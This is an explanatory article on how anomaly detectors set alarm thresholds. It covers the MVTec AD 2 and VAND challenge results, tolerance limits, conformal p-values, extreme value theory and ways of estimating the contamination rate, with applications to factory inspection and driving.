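MVTec AD 2, a dataset from the machine-vision company MVTec, makes participants choose a threshold themselves. It has more than 8,000 high-resolution images of eight products, such as cans, fabric and walnuts. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced it because the leading detectors on older benchmarks often differed by less than one percentage point. The training and validation images contain no defects. Some of the test images come with labels for development, but MVTec keeps the labels for the rest on its server.

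The hidden part has two versions of the same scenes. One uses the lighting of the training images, and the other mixes familiar and unfamiliar lighting. Any threshold fitted to the training images therefore also has to work under lighting absent from those images.

The industrial track of the 2025 Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection (VAND) challenge used this dataset. Participants uploaded their anomaly scores and finished masks, and the server ranked entries by the pixel-level F1 of the masks. In the organisers' report, *From Benchmarks to Reality*, Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) call threshold selection indispensable for deployment and say that researchers often neglect it.

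The winning entry, ISVL, reached an F1 of 53.8% under familiar lighting and 51.4% under mixed lighting. The best of the organisers' older baseline detectors reached 21.8% and 16.7%, and PatchCore reached 3.7% and 3.4%. These scores are low compared with the AUROC above 99% that detectors had already reached on the original MVTec AD. The gap reflects harder defects and a stricter metric as well as the need to commit to a threshold, so it does not show how much choosing a threshold alone lowers the score.

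The organisers limited each account to two submissions a week to discourage tuning against the hidden labels. Over the seven-week challenge, each account could still make about 14 submissions and receive a score for each. The rules required teams to train on normal images only but did not otherwise restrict methods, so teams could use the labelled public test images to set their thresholds.

*SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) stores features from 16 normal images of each product and scores a test image by its distance from them. It then adjusts the threshold to maximise F1 on the public test set. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) reports that each product had its own threshold. SuperAD came fourth, with 47.8% under familiar lighting and 43.2% under mixed lighting.

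The rules changed for 2026, when VAND ran an industrial track with MVTec AD 2 and a new retail track. According to Roming and colleagues, who entered the industrial track, entrants had to use one architecture and one set of settings for all eight products, and thresholds had to be fixed constants or come automatically from the training data. Their method, SuperADD, sets its threshold by holding out an eighth of the normal training images, taking the 95th percentile of their scores and multiplying it by a constant between 1.3 and 1.5. They chose this range because it worked well in their experiments, so some knowledge of defects may have influenced it, but far less than tuning eight separate thresholds would require.

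SuperADD scored 57.4% and 54.4%, higher than both SuperAD and the 2025 winner, which shows that a method can be competitive without thresholds tuned on test data. Roming and colleagues also changed the feature extractor, how they cut up images and how they clean up the masks, so the result does not show that the new threshold rule is better than the old one. The threshold can still miss part of a defect. In one photograph of sheet metal, a scratch is clearly visible in the scores, but the mask includes only part of it.

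The labelled public images would have been a poor guide to the hidden ones anyway. On wall plugs, SuperADD's F1 fell from 79.2% on the public test set to 26.4% on the hidden set with familiar lighting. Roming and colleagues attribute the drop to subtler defects and fewer defective pixels. On fabric, SuperAD's F1 was higher on the hidden images (77.4%) than on those used to tune its threshold (28.2%).

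The 2025 challenge also had a second track, which shows how an oracle threshold can flatter a useless detector. Participants had to spot faulty products from one to eight normal examples, and the ranking used F1-max per image. Random scores achieved 77.3%. With random scores, the best threshold is the one that flags every image, so recall is 100% and precision equals the share π of faulty images:

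F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

Flagging every image as faulty gives an F1 of 77.3%, which implies that about 63% of the images are faulty. WinCLIP, an established detector that compares images with text descriptions, scored 78.0%, less than one point higher. The winner's 93.6% is a real improvement, but it should be compared with 77.3%, not with zero. The same detectors would get very different scores on a production line where one part in a thousand is faulty.

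### The same scores, ranked and cut

*RoBiS* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the runner-up in the 2025 industrial track, reports three server-computed results for each product under familiar lighting. AU-PRO uses the raw scores and covers a range of thresholds. It is the area under a curve that plots how much of each defect region the detector finds against the false-alarm rate, here up to 5%. Image F1 measures only how well the detector sorts whole images into good and faulty, while mask F1 compares the submitted masks with the labels pixel by pixel.

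| Product | AU-PRO | Image F1 | Mask F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 79.5% | 83.8% | 87.5% |
| Walnuts | 77.1% | 85.4% | 67.1% |
| Vials | 76.8% | 84.6% | 48.7% |
| Sheet metal | 75.5% | 87.7% | 71.0% |
| Fruit jelly | 74.5% | 87.4% | 53.6% |
| Rice | 62.3% | 72.0% | 63.9% |
| Wall plugs | 62.2% | 75.2% | 14.4% |
| Cans | 30.3% | 60.9% | 1.9% |

Rice and wall plugs have nearly the same AU-PRO, but the mask F1 for rice is more than four times as high. Vials rank third by AU-PRO and sixth by mask F1. For cans, the detector has an image F1 of 61%, but its masks are almost entirely wrong. That 61% may partly reflect the proportion of faulty images in the test set, since flagging most images gives a respectable image F1 when many of them are faulty.

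The threshold does not explain every gap in this table. AU-PRO gives each defect region equal weight, whereas mask F1 counts pixels. Under pixel F1, a defect of 5,000 pixels counts a thousand times as much as one of five pixels, the size of the smallest defect in the dataset, so Zhang and colleagues are wrong to prefer it on the grounds that it treats defects of all sizes equally. When defects are tiny, even a low false-alarm rate flags far more normal pixels than there are defective ones. SuperAD's F1 for cans on the public test set was 0.18% even with a threshold tuned on those images, so a better threshold could not have fixed the low score.

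Li and colleagues' results roughly separate the effect of missing labels from that of poor scores. On the public test set, their scores had an F1-max of 35.5%, which they describe as the theoretical upper bound for the mask F1. An automatic method that sets the threshold from each image's own scores, without labels, reached 34.4%. Averaged over the eight products, the missing labels lowered the F1 by about one point, and most of the shortfall came from the scores themselves.

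Li and colleagues then used a general-purpose segmentation model to redraw the outline of each flagged region, which raised F1 to 46.9%, well above the supposed upper bound, F1-max. That bound applies only to thresholding a given set of scores, and later processing can fill in pixels that no threshold would select. However, they adapted this processing to each product, for instance by omitting it for rice, and the 2026 rules no longer allow product-specific settings.

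### When threshold-free metrics are enough

There is a sound argument for comparing detectors without a threshold. A factory that makes brake parts and one that makes packaging have different costs for a miss, and a researcher publishing a new anomaly score knows neither. If π is the share of outliers, the average loss per input is

loss = π × (cost of a miss) × (1 − recall) + (1 − π) × (cost of a false alarm) × (false-alarm rate)

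If one detector has higher recall than another at every false-alarm rate, it can achieve a loss at least as low for any π and any weighting of misses and false alarms. A researcher can then recommend it without knowing where the customer will set the threshold. Requiring everyone to submit masks would also mix scoring skill with thresholding skill, since a team with a better score could lose to a team with a better threshold rule.

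The argument fails when the ROC curves cross. PatchCore has a slightly higher AUROC than MMR on VAD, but MMR has the lower false-alarm rate at 98% recall, so PatchCore must be better elsewhere on the curve. A factory that can tolerate 2% misses should choose MMR despite its lower AUROC. AUROC gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate, including those that no customer would accept.

This weighting is especially unhelpful for driving. Suppose a car can tolerate false alarms on at most 0.01% of normal inputs. The part of the curve below that rate contributes at most 0.0001 to AUROC. If one detector has an AUROC of 0.990 and another 0.991, the difference is ten times the maximum contribution of the usable range, so the detector with the lower AUROC could still be better for the car. Some industrial papers measure the area only up to a 5% false-alarm rate, which helps, but that range is still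 500 times as wide as the one this car could use.

A low AUROC is more conclusive than a high one, because choosing the threshold more carefully does little to help a detector that ranks items poorly. Existing anomaly detectors reached an AUROC of at most 57% on *Kaputt* (Hofer, 2025), a dataset of over 230,000 retail logistics images and the predecessor of the one in VAND's 2026 retail track. Even the best of them scored a damaged item above an intact one only 57% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

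## Setting a threshold from normal data alone

An engineer with no labelled outliers usually has plenty of normal data, such as thousands of hours of empty road recorded by a fleet or photographs of good parts from a production line. These data are enough to choose a threshold by its false-alarm rate. The methods for doing so differ mainly in how many normal inputs they need and how strong a guarantee they can give.

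### Standard deviations and quantiles

One of the simplest rules sets the threshold at the mean of the normal scores plus a multiple, often three, of their standard deviation. *FourStat* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection in time series, lists this kind of rule among the common options. With a multiple of three, 0.13% of normal inputs score above the threshold if the scores follow a bell curve. An exponential distribution raises that share to 1.8%, about 14 times as many.

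A quantile, such as the 950th of 1,000 sorted scores in the earlier example, works whatever the shape of the distribution. But the scores have to come from images that were not used to build the detector.

### Why training images give the wrong threshold

In *The Threshold Paradox*, Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi compared thresholds tuned on test labels with thresholds set from normal training images alone. They tested Dinomaly, a leading detector that learns to reconstruct the features of normal images and flags what it reconstructs badly, on the MVTec AD dataset. Its accuracy was 0.98 with the threshold tuned on test labels, but fell to 0.79 when they fitted a smooth density curve to the training scores and set the threshold at its 97.5th percentile.

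Recall at the new threshold was 1.00, so the lost accuracy all came from false alarms. Together with the reported F1 of 0.87, these figures imply that well over half of the normal test images raised an alarm, when the percentile should have allowed only 2.5%.

A threshold set from training scores can be too low because the detector gives lower scores to images it has already seen. PatchCore shows this most clearly, because it stores patches from the training images for comparison. A training image therefore has an exact or very close match in memory. A new image of an equally good part does not, so it scores higher. PatchCore separates good and faulty test images almost perfectly, yet a threshold taken from its training scores flags many of the good ones.

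The remedy is to set the threshold on normal images held back from training. Cools and colleagues did this for their own detector, which adds a reconstruction stage to Dinomaly. They trained on 75% of the normal images and used the other 25% to set the threshold. The detector reached an accuracy of 0.95 and a recall of 0.98. They credit the reconstruction stage, though the held-out images may matter as much. The figures still imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 10%, several times the intended 2.5%. Some of these false alarms may be real defects, because Cools and colleagues found a loose thread, a cracked hazelnut and misaligned zip teeth among test images labelled "good".

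Thresholds tuned on labelled defects have a different weakness, which is that they can overfit to the defects collected for tuning. When Cools and colleagues tuned the threshold for leather with only a tenth of the labelled defects, it missed 30 of the 92 in the full test set. For tiles, they left out two related kinds of surface damage during tuning, and the resulting threshold missed 28 of 30 defects. A threshold set from normal images can't overfit in this way because it doesn't depend on any defect examples.

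### How many normal images a promise needs

Even with held-out images, a sample quantile is only an estimate of the true quantile. If a team sets its threshold at the 950th-lowest score from 1,000 normal images, the chance that its true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% is a little over half. To be 95% sure of staying at or below 5%, the team needs to use about the 962nd-lowest score.

Deng calculates this safety margin with a tolerance limit, a method he traces to the statistician Samuel Wilks in 1941. Let q be the score that a share α of all normal inputs exceed. Nobody knows q, but a threshold at or above it keeps the false-alarm rate within α. Now take m independent normal scores, sort them in ascending order and put the threshold at the r-th. It lies at or above q if at least m − r + 1 of the scores do. Each score does so with probability α, so their number Z follows a binomial distribution,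 and the requirement becomes

P(Z ≥ m − r + 1) ≥ 1 − δ, with Z ~ Binomial(m, α)

where 1 − δ is the desired confidence. The shape of the score distribution has dropped out of the calculation. Deng also proves that the result holds when scores tie, provided that an alarm requires a score strictly above the threshold.

The most cautious threshold is the highest of the m scores. It is good enough if at least one score reached the top α of the distribution:

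1 − (1 − α)^m ≥ 1 − δ

Solving for α gives the lowest rate that m normal images can support, and solving for m gives the fewest images that a target rate requires:

α_min = 1 − δ^(1/m)

m_min = ln δ / ln(1 − α), rounded up

With 150 images and 95% confidence, α_min = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) = 1.98%. A target of 1% needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so 299 images. With only 150, even the highest score gives 78% confidence that the rate is no more than 1%. Deng lists the requirements for several targets:

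| Target false-alarm rate | Threshold with 150 normal images | Fewest normal images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 142nd score | 29 |
| 5% | 148th score | 59 |
| 2% | 150th (highest) score | 149 |
| 1% | none is high enough | 299 |
| 0.1% | none is high enough | 2,995 |

The last column gives the minimum number of normal images, and using only that many lowers recall. With 29 images, a 10% target requires setting the threshold at the highest normal score, which new normal images exceed only 1 time in 30 on average. With 150 images, the threshold can drop to the 142nd-lowest score, for an average false-alarm rate of 9/151, or 6%. More normal images allow a false-alarm rate closer to the one the engineer will accept, and the lower threshold catches at least as many outliers.

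Deng's measurements agree with the theory. He tested three detectors under each of the three lighting set-ups in Krassnig and Gruber's dataset of printed car parts. For each combination, he used 300 normal images to build the detector, 150 to set the threshold and 200 to measure the false-alarm rate. The target was a rate of at most 10%, and the average rates for the nine combinations ranged from 4.8% to 6.8%.

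On a second dataset, of magnetic tiles, he set six thresholds. One exceeded the target false-alarm rate, with false alarms on 97 of 786 normal images (12.3%). The confidence level at the 142nd score is 96.9%, so about 3 thresholds in 100 should exceed the target. One in six is somewhat unlucky but doesn't contradict the method.

### One false alarm an hour

A road detector needs a far lower rate than a factory. Suppose a car scores 10 frames a second and may raise one false alarm an hour. That is one in 36,000 frames, and m_min comes to about 108,000 independent normal frames. (For small rates at 95% confidence, m_min is close to 3/α.)

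A camera records 108,000 frames in three hours, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, and so are their scores. Deng advises calibrating on independent units, such as production batches instead of single images. For a car, one could record the highest score in each minute of driving. One minute with an alarm per hour is a rate of 1 in 60, which requires 179 independent minutes for calibration.

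The 179 minutes again come to about three hours, but consecutive minutes on one motorway share the same road surface, light and weather, so they are far from independent. If a single drive supplies only one independent minute, the team needs 179 separate drives, chosen to represent the roads and conditions that the car will meet. If an alarm triggered hard braking, the false-alarm rate would need to be much lower. Limiting false alarms to one per 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours of independent driving with no score above the threshold.

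### Conformal p-values

Another way to use the calibration set is to convert each new score into a p-value, which says how unusual the score would be for a normal input. For a new score s and n calibration scores, the formula in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

Suppose a team has 999 calibration frames, and only three of them score at least as high as a new frame containing a sleigh. The sleigh frame's p-value is (3 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.004. An ordinary frame that scores below 420 of the calibration frames gets a p-value of 0.421. If the team raises an alarm whenever p is at most 0.01, only the sleigh frame triggers one.

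The rule has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. If the new frame is normal, it is one more draw from the same source, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, and the chance that it lands in the top ten is 1%. The 1 in the numerator counts the new frame itself, and without it a p-value could be zero.

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that such guarantees require only exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the data would not change their joint distribution. The guarantees hold for small samples and for any model, even a very poor one.

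Araz and Spannowsky point out an easy way to check the calibration. On a second set of held-out normal data, p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% of them should fall below 0.05. If 40% do, something is wrong with the calibration set. This check would have revealed the problem with thresholds based on PatchCore's training images before anyone used them.

With n calibration images, a p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). For 150 images the minimum is 0.66%, so a system set to raise an alarm at p ≤ 0.5% would never raise one, however strange the input. A false-alarm rate of one in 36,000 frames requires 35,999 calibration frames, a third of the 108,000 required by the tolerance limit.

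The conformal method needs fewer frames because its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn. With 35,999 independent frames and the threshold at the highest score, 37% of teams would exceed the target of one false alarm an hour, even though the average across all teams would meet it. A manufacturer that uses a single calibration set for every car therefore has no assurance that its own threshold will meet the target.

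*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) examines how far the false-alarm rate can stray from its target when the threshold is set from a single calibration set. For a target α and n calibration inputs, the actual rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 100 inputs and a 10% target, the actual rate has a 5–6% chance of being above 15%. With 1,600 inputs and a 1% target, it still has about a 3% chance of being above 1.5%. The relative spread is roughly 1/√(nα), so it depends on the expected number of calibration scores above the threshold, which is only 16 in the second case.

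Bates and colleagues raise the p-values to get a guarantee for the particular calibration set being used, which they call a calibration-conditional guarantee. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, one of their adjustments raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, to 0.0046.

Their guarantee covers all thresholds at once, so an engineer can look at the whole curve of possible false-alarm rates before picking one, whereas Deng's tolerance limit covers only a single target fixed in advance. The bound is looser as a result. For a threshold at the highest of 1,000 scores, the adjustment bounds the false-alarm rate at 0.46%, compared with 0.23% for a tolerance limit at the same confidence.

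### Many inputs at once

When outliers are rare, most alarms can be false even at a low false-alarm rate. An alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of N inputs from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ k × α / N

It then raises an alarm for the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Here α is the tolerated share of alarms that are false, not the false-alarm rate, which is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm.

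With 1,000 parts from one shift and a tolerated share of 10%, 20 parts with p-values of 0.002 or less all qualify, since 20 × 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.002. If only one part is faulty and the other p-values are unremarkable, that part needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less, which is impossible with fewer than 9,999 calibration images. For one sleigh in 10,000 frames, the minimum rises to 99,999. The procedure needs more calibration images when outliers are rarer. It also needs the whole batch before it can flag anything, so it suits end-of-shift inspection in a factory better than obstacle detection in a moving car.

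All the p-values in a batch depend on the same calibration set, so if the calibration scores happen to be low, all the p-values will be too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average. But Fisher's method, which pools a batch's p-values to test whether it contains any outliers, can exceed its nominal error rate. With a nominal rate of 5% and three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, its actual error rate approaches 20.5% in large samples.

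They also tested the procedure on seven public datasets, with a standard correction for the share of normal inputs. Outliers made up 10% of each test set, and the tolerated share of false discoveries was 20%. The average share of false discoveries ranged from 2.5% to 20.2%, so the method controlled them as intended. Average recall ranged from 0% on a set of object images to 98% on space shuttle data.

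Firmer guarantees also cost detections. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the switch to calibration-conditional p-values cut average recall from 42% to 10%.

### Extrapolating the tail

If an engineer cannot collect 108,000 independent frames, they can fit a curve to the highest normal scores and extend it beyond the data. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) traces the mathematics to a 1953 North Sea storm that flooded the Dutch coast and killed more than 1,800 people there. Statisticians then had to work out how high to build dikes so that waves would almost never top them. An ordinary quantile could not answer this, because it gives zero probability to any wave higher than those on record.

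Their tool was extreme value theory. Its central result for this purpose is that, for most common distributions, the part of the tail above a high enough level u takes one of a small family of shapes, known as generalized Pareto distributions:

P(S > u + y, given S > u) ≈ (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ)

The scale σ describes how spread out the excesses are, and the shape γ describes how quickly the tail thins out. A negative γ means that scores have an upper limit, γ = 0 gives an exponential tail, and a positive γ gives a heavy tail in which very high scores are less rare. The method, called peaks over threshold, fits σ and γ to the scores above u and solves for the threshold θ that gives the target rate α:

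θ = u + (σ/γ) × [(αn/N_u)^(−γ) − 1]

where n is the number of normal scores and N_u the number above u.

Suppose a team has 10,000 independent normal frames, 200 of which score above u = 5, and the fit gives σ = 1 and γ = 0.1. If the team allows one false alarm in 36,000 frames, αn/N_u is 1/720 and the threshold is 14.3. This method uses less than a tenth of the frames that the tolerance limit requires.

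The saving depends on γ, which is hard to estimate. With 200 excesses, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.08, so the true value could easily be 0 or 0.2. If γ is 0.2 and σ is still 1, a threshold of 14.3 gives nearly four false alarms an hour instead of one. If γ is 0, the same threshold gives one false alarm every 15 hours, so it is higher than it needs to be.

Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) point out in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that there is no information where there are no data, so any guarantee there needs extra assumptions. One such assumption is that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the highest observed score. This would fail for a car if the highest scores had a separate cause that never occurred during calibration, such as low sun on a wet road. The method of Siffer and colleagues also assumes that scores are independent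 and, in its basic form, that their distribution does not change over time.

The engineer must choose u as well. A low u gives more excesses, but many come from the body of the distribution, where the Pareto shape need not hold, while a high u leaves too few for a stable fit. Zhang and Du set u at the 90th percentile. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) sets it at the 98th and requires at least 30 excesses, which means at least 1,500 scores. It describes its 1% setting as a target false-positive rate, not a guaranteed one. According to *Robust Modeling of Extremes in the Presence of Inliers* (2026), the usual ways of choosing u are highly subjective and typically leave out the uncertainty the choice adds.

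In *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, Asadi (2026) compared target and actual false-alarm rates on seven datasets. With a 1% target, the actual rate was between 0.96% and 1.14% on the five datasets with 3 to 16 features, 1.8% on the one with 36 features, and 4.1% on the one with 64. With a 0.1% target, the actual rate on the 64-feature dataset was 1.2%, twelve times the target.

Asadi attributes the excess to the difficulty of modelling normal data with many features. But he set the thresholds on training scores, so part of the excess may come from the same fault that Cools and colleagues found. He also didn't test rates below one divided by the number of normal scores. An ordinary quantile could have reached both of his targets, so his results don't show how well the method extrapolates to one alarm in 36,000.

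### How PixOOD turns two measurements into an error rate

PixOOD, the street-scene detector from Vojíř and colleagues, builds a false-alarm rate into its score. For each class, it reduces an image patch to two numbers, the class logit and the distance to the nearest stored representative. A couple of hundred normal samples are enough to estimate a distribution in two dimensions, but far too few in the 1,024 dimensions of the original features.

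They model the normal patches as a Gaussian, a two-dimensional bell curve fitted to the training data. For outliers they have no data, so they assume a second Gaussian, centred on zero and very broad, to represent objects that could land almost anywhere. Each patch z then gets a likelihood ratio:

r(z) = p(z given normal) / p(z given outlier)

A patch counts as an outlier if r(z) is at or below a cutoff μ. Neyman and Pearson showed that, for these two distributions, no other rule with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer outliers. Vojíř and colleagues choose the largest μ that keeps the false-alarm rate within the allowed limit. They then tabulate the false-alarm rate for each value of r and define the anomaly score as one minus that rate, so a threshold of 0.95 gives 5% false alarms on the data used for the fit.

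Their benchmark tables, unlike the method, treat outliers as the positive class, so the error terms differ between the two:

| Term in the PixOOD paper | Meaning here |
|---|---|
| False negative rate on the in-distribution data | False-alarm rate |
| False positive rate, in the description of the method | Miss rate |
| FPR, in the benchmark tables | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |

If the outlier model is wrong, the false-alarm rate is unaffected, because the method computes that rate from normal data only. But the boundary may be in the wrong place, which would make the detector miss more outliers than necessary. If the Gaussian fits the normal patches badly in the tail, the false-alarm rate will be wrong.

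Vojíř and colleagues fit the final mapping on training data. The resulting bias is probably smaller than PatchCore's, because each distance is to one of at most 1,000 representatives per class rather than to every training patch. Their benchmark tables report average precision, FPR95 and a component F1 averaged over thresholds. These metrics don't show whether a threshold of 0.95 gives 5% false alarms on a new road.

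Vojíř and colleagues say that the method is calibrated to the appearance of the training data rather than to the meaning of its classes. For example, it flags mountains and a car with a see-through convertible roof, neither of which appears in Cityscapes.

The rate is also per patch, not per frame. A Cityscapes image at PixOOD's working resolution contains 8,192 patches, so a 5% rate means about 410 false alarms in an average frame. The number of frames with at least one false alarm depends on how strongly neighbouring patches are correlated.

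Users can calibrate each class separately or all classes together. With separate calibration, a 5% limit on false alarms applies to every class. With joint calibration, the limit applies to the training data as a whole, so a rare class could have a much higher rate if common classes such as road have a lower one. A car could then brake falsely more often on an uncommon surface such as cobblestones.

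### Known false alarms, unknown misses

Deng used labelled defects only after fixing each threshold, so his results show what recall is possible at a controlled false-alarm rate. The table gives averages over three random splits of the normal images. Recall is measured on point defects only, and AUROC on all defect types. DINOv2 here refers to a PatchCore-like memory that uses features from a different pretrained network. PaDiM fits a Gaussian to the features at each position in the image.

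| Detector | Lighting | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | LSM-2 | 0.974 | 6.8% | 70.7% |
| DINOv2 | ASM | 0.942 | 5.3% | 70.7% |
| DINOv2 | LSM-1 | 0.927 | 6.7% | 56.5% |
| PatchCore | ASM | 0.860 | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| PaDiM | LSM-2 | 0.923 | 5.8% | 31.3% |
| PatchCore | LSM-2 | 0.893 | 6.7% | 26.3% |
| PatchCore | LSM-1 | 0.752 | 6.5% | 13.0% |
| PaDiM | LSM-1 | 0.633 | 6.8% | 10.1% |
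| PaDiM | ASM | 0.802 | 4.8% | 8.9% |

The false-alarm rates are all within two percentage points of each other, but recall varies eightfold. AUROC doesn't predict recall well either. DINOv2 under LSM-1 and PaDiM under LSM-2 have nearly the same AUROC, but one detects 57% of the point defects and the other 31%.

The first row averages over the results reported earlier, which ranged from 45.5% to 87.9% on the same defects. Each split changed both the stored images and the 150 images used to set the threshold, so the threshold may not explain all of the difference. But AUROC hardly changed, which suggests that the splits mainly affected the cut-off rather than the ranking. A factory with only one set of normal images could not tell which of the three results it had.

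Even these recall figures may be too high, because an alarm counts as a detection no matter which part of the image triggered it. Under ASM lighting, PatchCore raised 43 alarms on defective images, but its highest-scoring patch touched the defect in only 3 of them.

Asadi's results show the same gap. On a set of handwritten digits, his detector had an AUROC of 0.969 and a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, close to the 1% target, but it caught 19% of the outliers. On a set of network connections, it caught all the outliers with a false-alarm rate of 0.96%.

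No amount of normal data would have revealed this difference in advance, because none of these methods uses outlier scores. A detector that scored every frame at random would meet a 1% false-alarm target as reliably as the best detector available, but it would miss 99% of the sleighs.

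## Recalibrating from unlabelled data collected in use

A threshold set on last year's normal images may not suit this year's roads. Once a detector is running, it also produces a steady supply of new images that reflect current conditions. As Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025), in *Medix*, point out, such data are easy to collect after deployment and include the kinds of outlier that the system actually meets. The drawback is that nobody has labelled them. They are a mixture:

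data collected in use = (1 − p) × normal inputs + p × outliers

Abbas and colleagues extract likely outliers from the unlabelled mixture and train a new detector on them. Their bound on the share of normal inputs discarded by mistake contains the term p/(1 − p), where p is the contamination rate (the share of outliers in the mixture). This term does not shrink with more data. Recalibration keeps the existing detector and uses the mixture only to move the threshold.

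### If the contamination rate is known

Suppose a factory knows that 2% of its parts are faulty. It can score 10,000 parts and set the threshold so that 200 score above it. If every faulty part scores higher than every good one, the alarms are exactly the 200 faulty parts. Otherwise, there are as many false alarms as misses, because the number of alarms equals the number of faulty parts. If 150 of the 200 alarms are for faulty parts, 50 alarms are false and 50 faulty parts are missed, so precision and recall are both 75%.

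Some detectors require the anomaly rate as a setting, but few users know it. One such detector is Isolation Forest, which scores an input by how few random splits it takes to separate it from the rest of the data. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) uses Isolation Forest to look for wrong labels and reports results for a range of rates, because no single value was justified.

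### Estimating the rate

Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2023), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, estimate the rate from the unlabelled data themselves. Their result is a distribution of plausible rates, which they reach in four steps:

1. Ten anomaly detectors score every input, so each input becomes a point with ten coordinates. A higher coordinate always means more anomalous.
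2. A mixture of Gaussians sorts the points into clusters, without a fixed number of clusters. Perini and colleagues assume that each cluster contains only normal inputs or only outliers.
3. The method ranks the clusters, putting those with high scores and little spread first. It then assigns a probability that the first cluster consists of outliers, a probability that the second does if the first does, and so on.
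4. These probabilities, combined with the sizes of the clusters, give the distribution of the contamination rate.

Suppose the top cluster holds 2% of the inputs and the next one 3%. If there is a 60% chance that only the first consists of outliers, a 30% chance that both do and a 10% chance that neither does, the average estimate of the outlier share is 0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.7%.

The probabilities in the third step depend on two numbers the user sets, the chance that the data contain no outliers and the chance that outliers make up more than 15% of the data. Perini and colleagues set both to 1% and rule out outlier rates above 25%.

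Perini and colleagues compared the method with 21 other threshold rules on 22 datasets, including two from wind turbines with icing blades. Its estimates of the anomaly rate were off by 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with 3.3 and 3.6 for the next two rules. The method had the smallest error on eight datasets, but on a few, such as Shuttle, it gave little probability to the true rate. With thresholds based on the average estimate, F1 was about 12% lower than with the true rate, compared with 13% lower for the runner-up. For the F1 comparison, they kept only the detectors that did best with the true rate, and selecting those detectors requires labels.

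An average error of 2.6 percentage points is tolerable if outliers make up 10% of the data, but it is 260 times the true rate if one frame in 10,000 shows an unknown object. Research on contamination mostly concerns much higher rates, typically between 0% and 20% according to *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025). The default settings are also poorly suited to driving, because they amount to 99% confidence that the data contain outliers, and most hours of driving contain none.

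PyThresh's *Benchmarks* compare the threshold rules in an open-source library on 16 datasets with six detectors. Each rule is scored by how much less its alarms correlate with the correct labels than alarms set using the true contamination rate. MIXMOD did best on average, and CLF varied least. Many rules beat a contamination rate guessed at random between 1% and 20%. But the winner changed when the developers repeated the test with more settings on ten of the datasets, so the ranking is not very stable. Some rules also depended strongly on the random seed, so the same scores can produce different thresholds on two runs.

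Most of the rules overestimated the contamination rate, which causes extra false alarms. The detectors' default rate of 10% would be far worse on a road, where nearly every alarm would be false.

### Different rates, identical scores

All these rules work best when outliers stand apart from the normal data. *ASTRA* (2026), a system for analysing astronomical data, flags objects with scores beyond the point where the upper tail departs from the curve expected of normal data. On ten test sets with outliers planted well away from the normal data, the share it flagged was within 0.0003 of the true share on average. In another sample, where the planted objects lay among the normal galaxies, it flagged none.

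No analysis of the scores could have done much better on that sample, because scores alone do not determine the outlier rate when outliers resemble the upper tail of the normal data. For example, if 100 parts out of 10,000 score well above the rest, they may be faulty, or they may be good parts with an unusual but harmless grain.

A clean set of normal scores helps, because it shows how long the normal tail is. It still leaves the rate open if some outliers look like typical normal inputs. In this example, outliers make up either 5% or 10% of the unlabelled data:

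| Score | Normal inputs | Outliers, if 5% | Outliers, if 10% | Unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 0% | 40% | 76% |
| Middle | 19% | 0% | 9.5% | 18.05% |
| High | 1% | 100% | 50.5% | 5.95% |

Both versions produce the last column exactly. The share of high scores is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95% in the first version and 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 50.5% = 5.95% in the second. A threshold just below the high scores gives a false alarm rate of 1% in both, but its recall is 100% in the first and 50.5% in the second.

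*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) gives the general rule and credits it to Blanchard and colleagues. Write N for the distribution of normal inputs and O for that of outliers. One can always count some normal-looking inputs as outliers without changing the total:

(1 − p)N + pO = (1 − p − d)N + (p + d)O′, where O′ = (pO + dN)/(p + d)

The data therefore set only a lower limit on the contamination rate. A result in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) can be used to calculate this limit from the range of scores where the ratio of unlabelled to normal data is lowest. In the table, the lowest ratio is 76/80 = 0.95, so at most 95% of the inputs are normal and at least 5% are outliers.

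The lower limit equals the true rate if no part of the outlier distribution is a scaled-down copy of the normal one, a condition called irreducibility. The two distributions may still overlap. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different centres, where the normal curve is at least as wide as the other. But nobody can confirm the condition from unlabelled data, because both versions in the table fit the data equally well.

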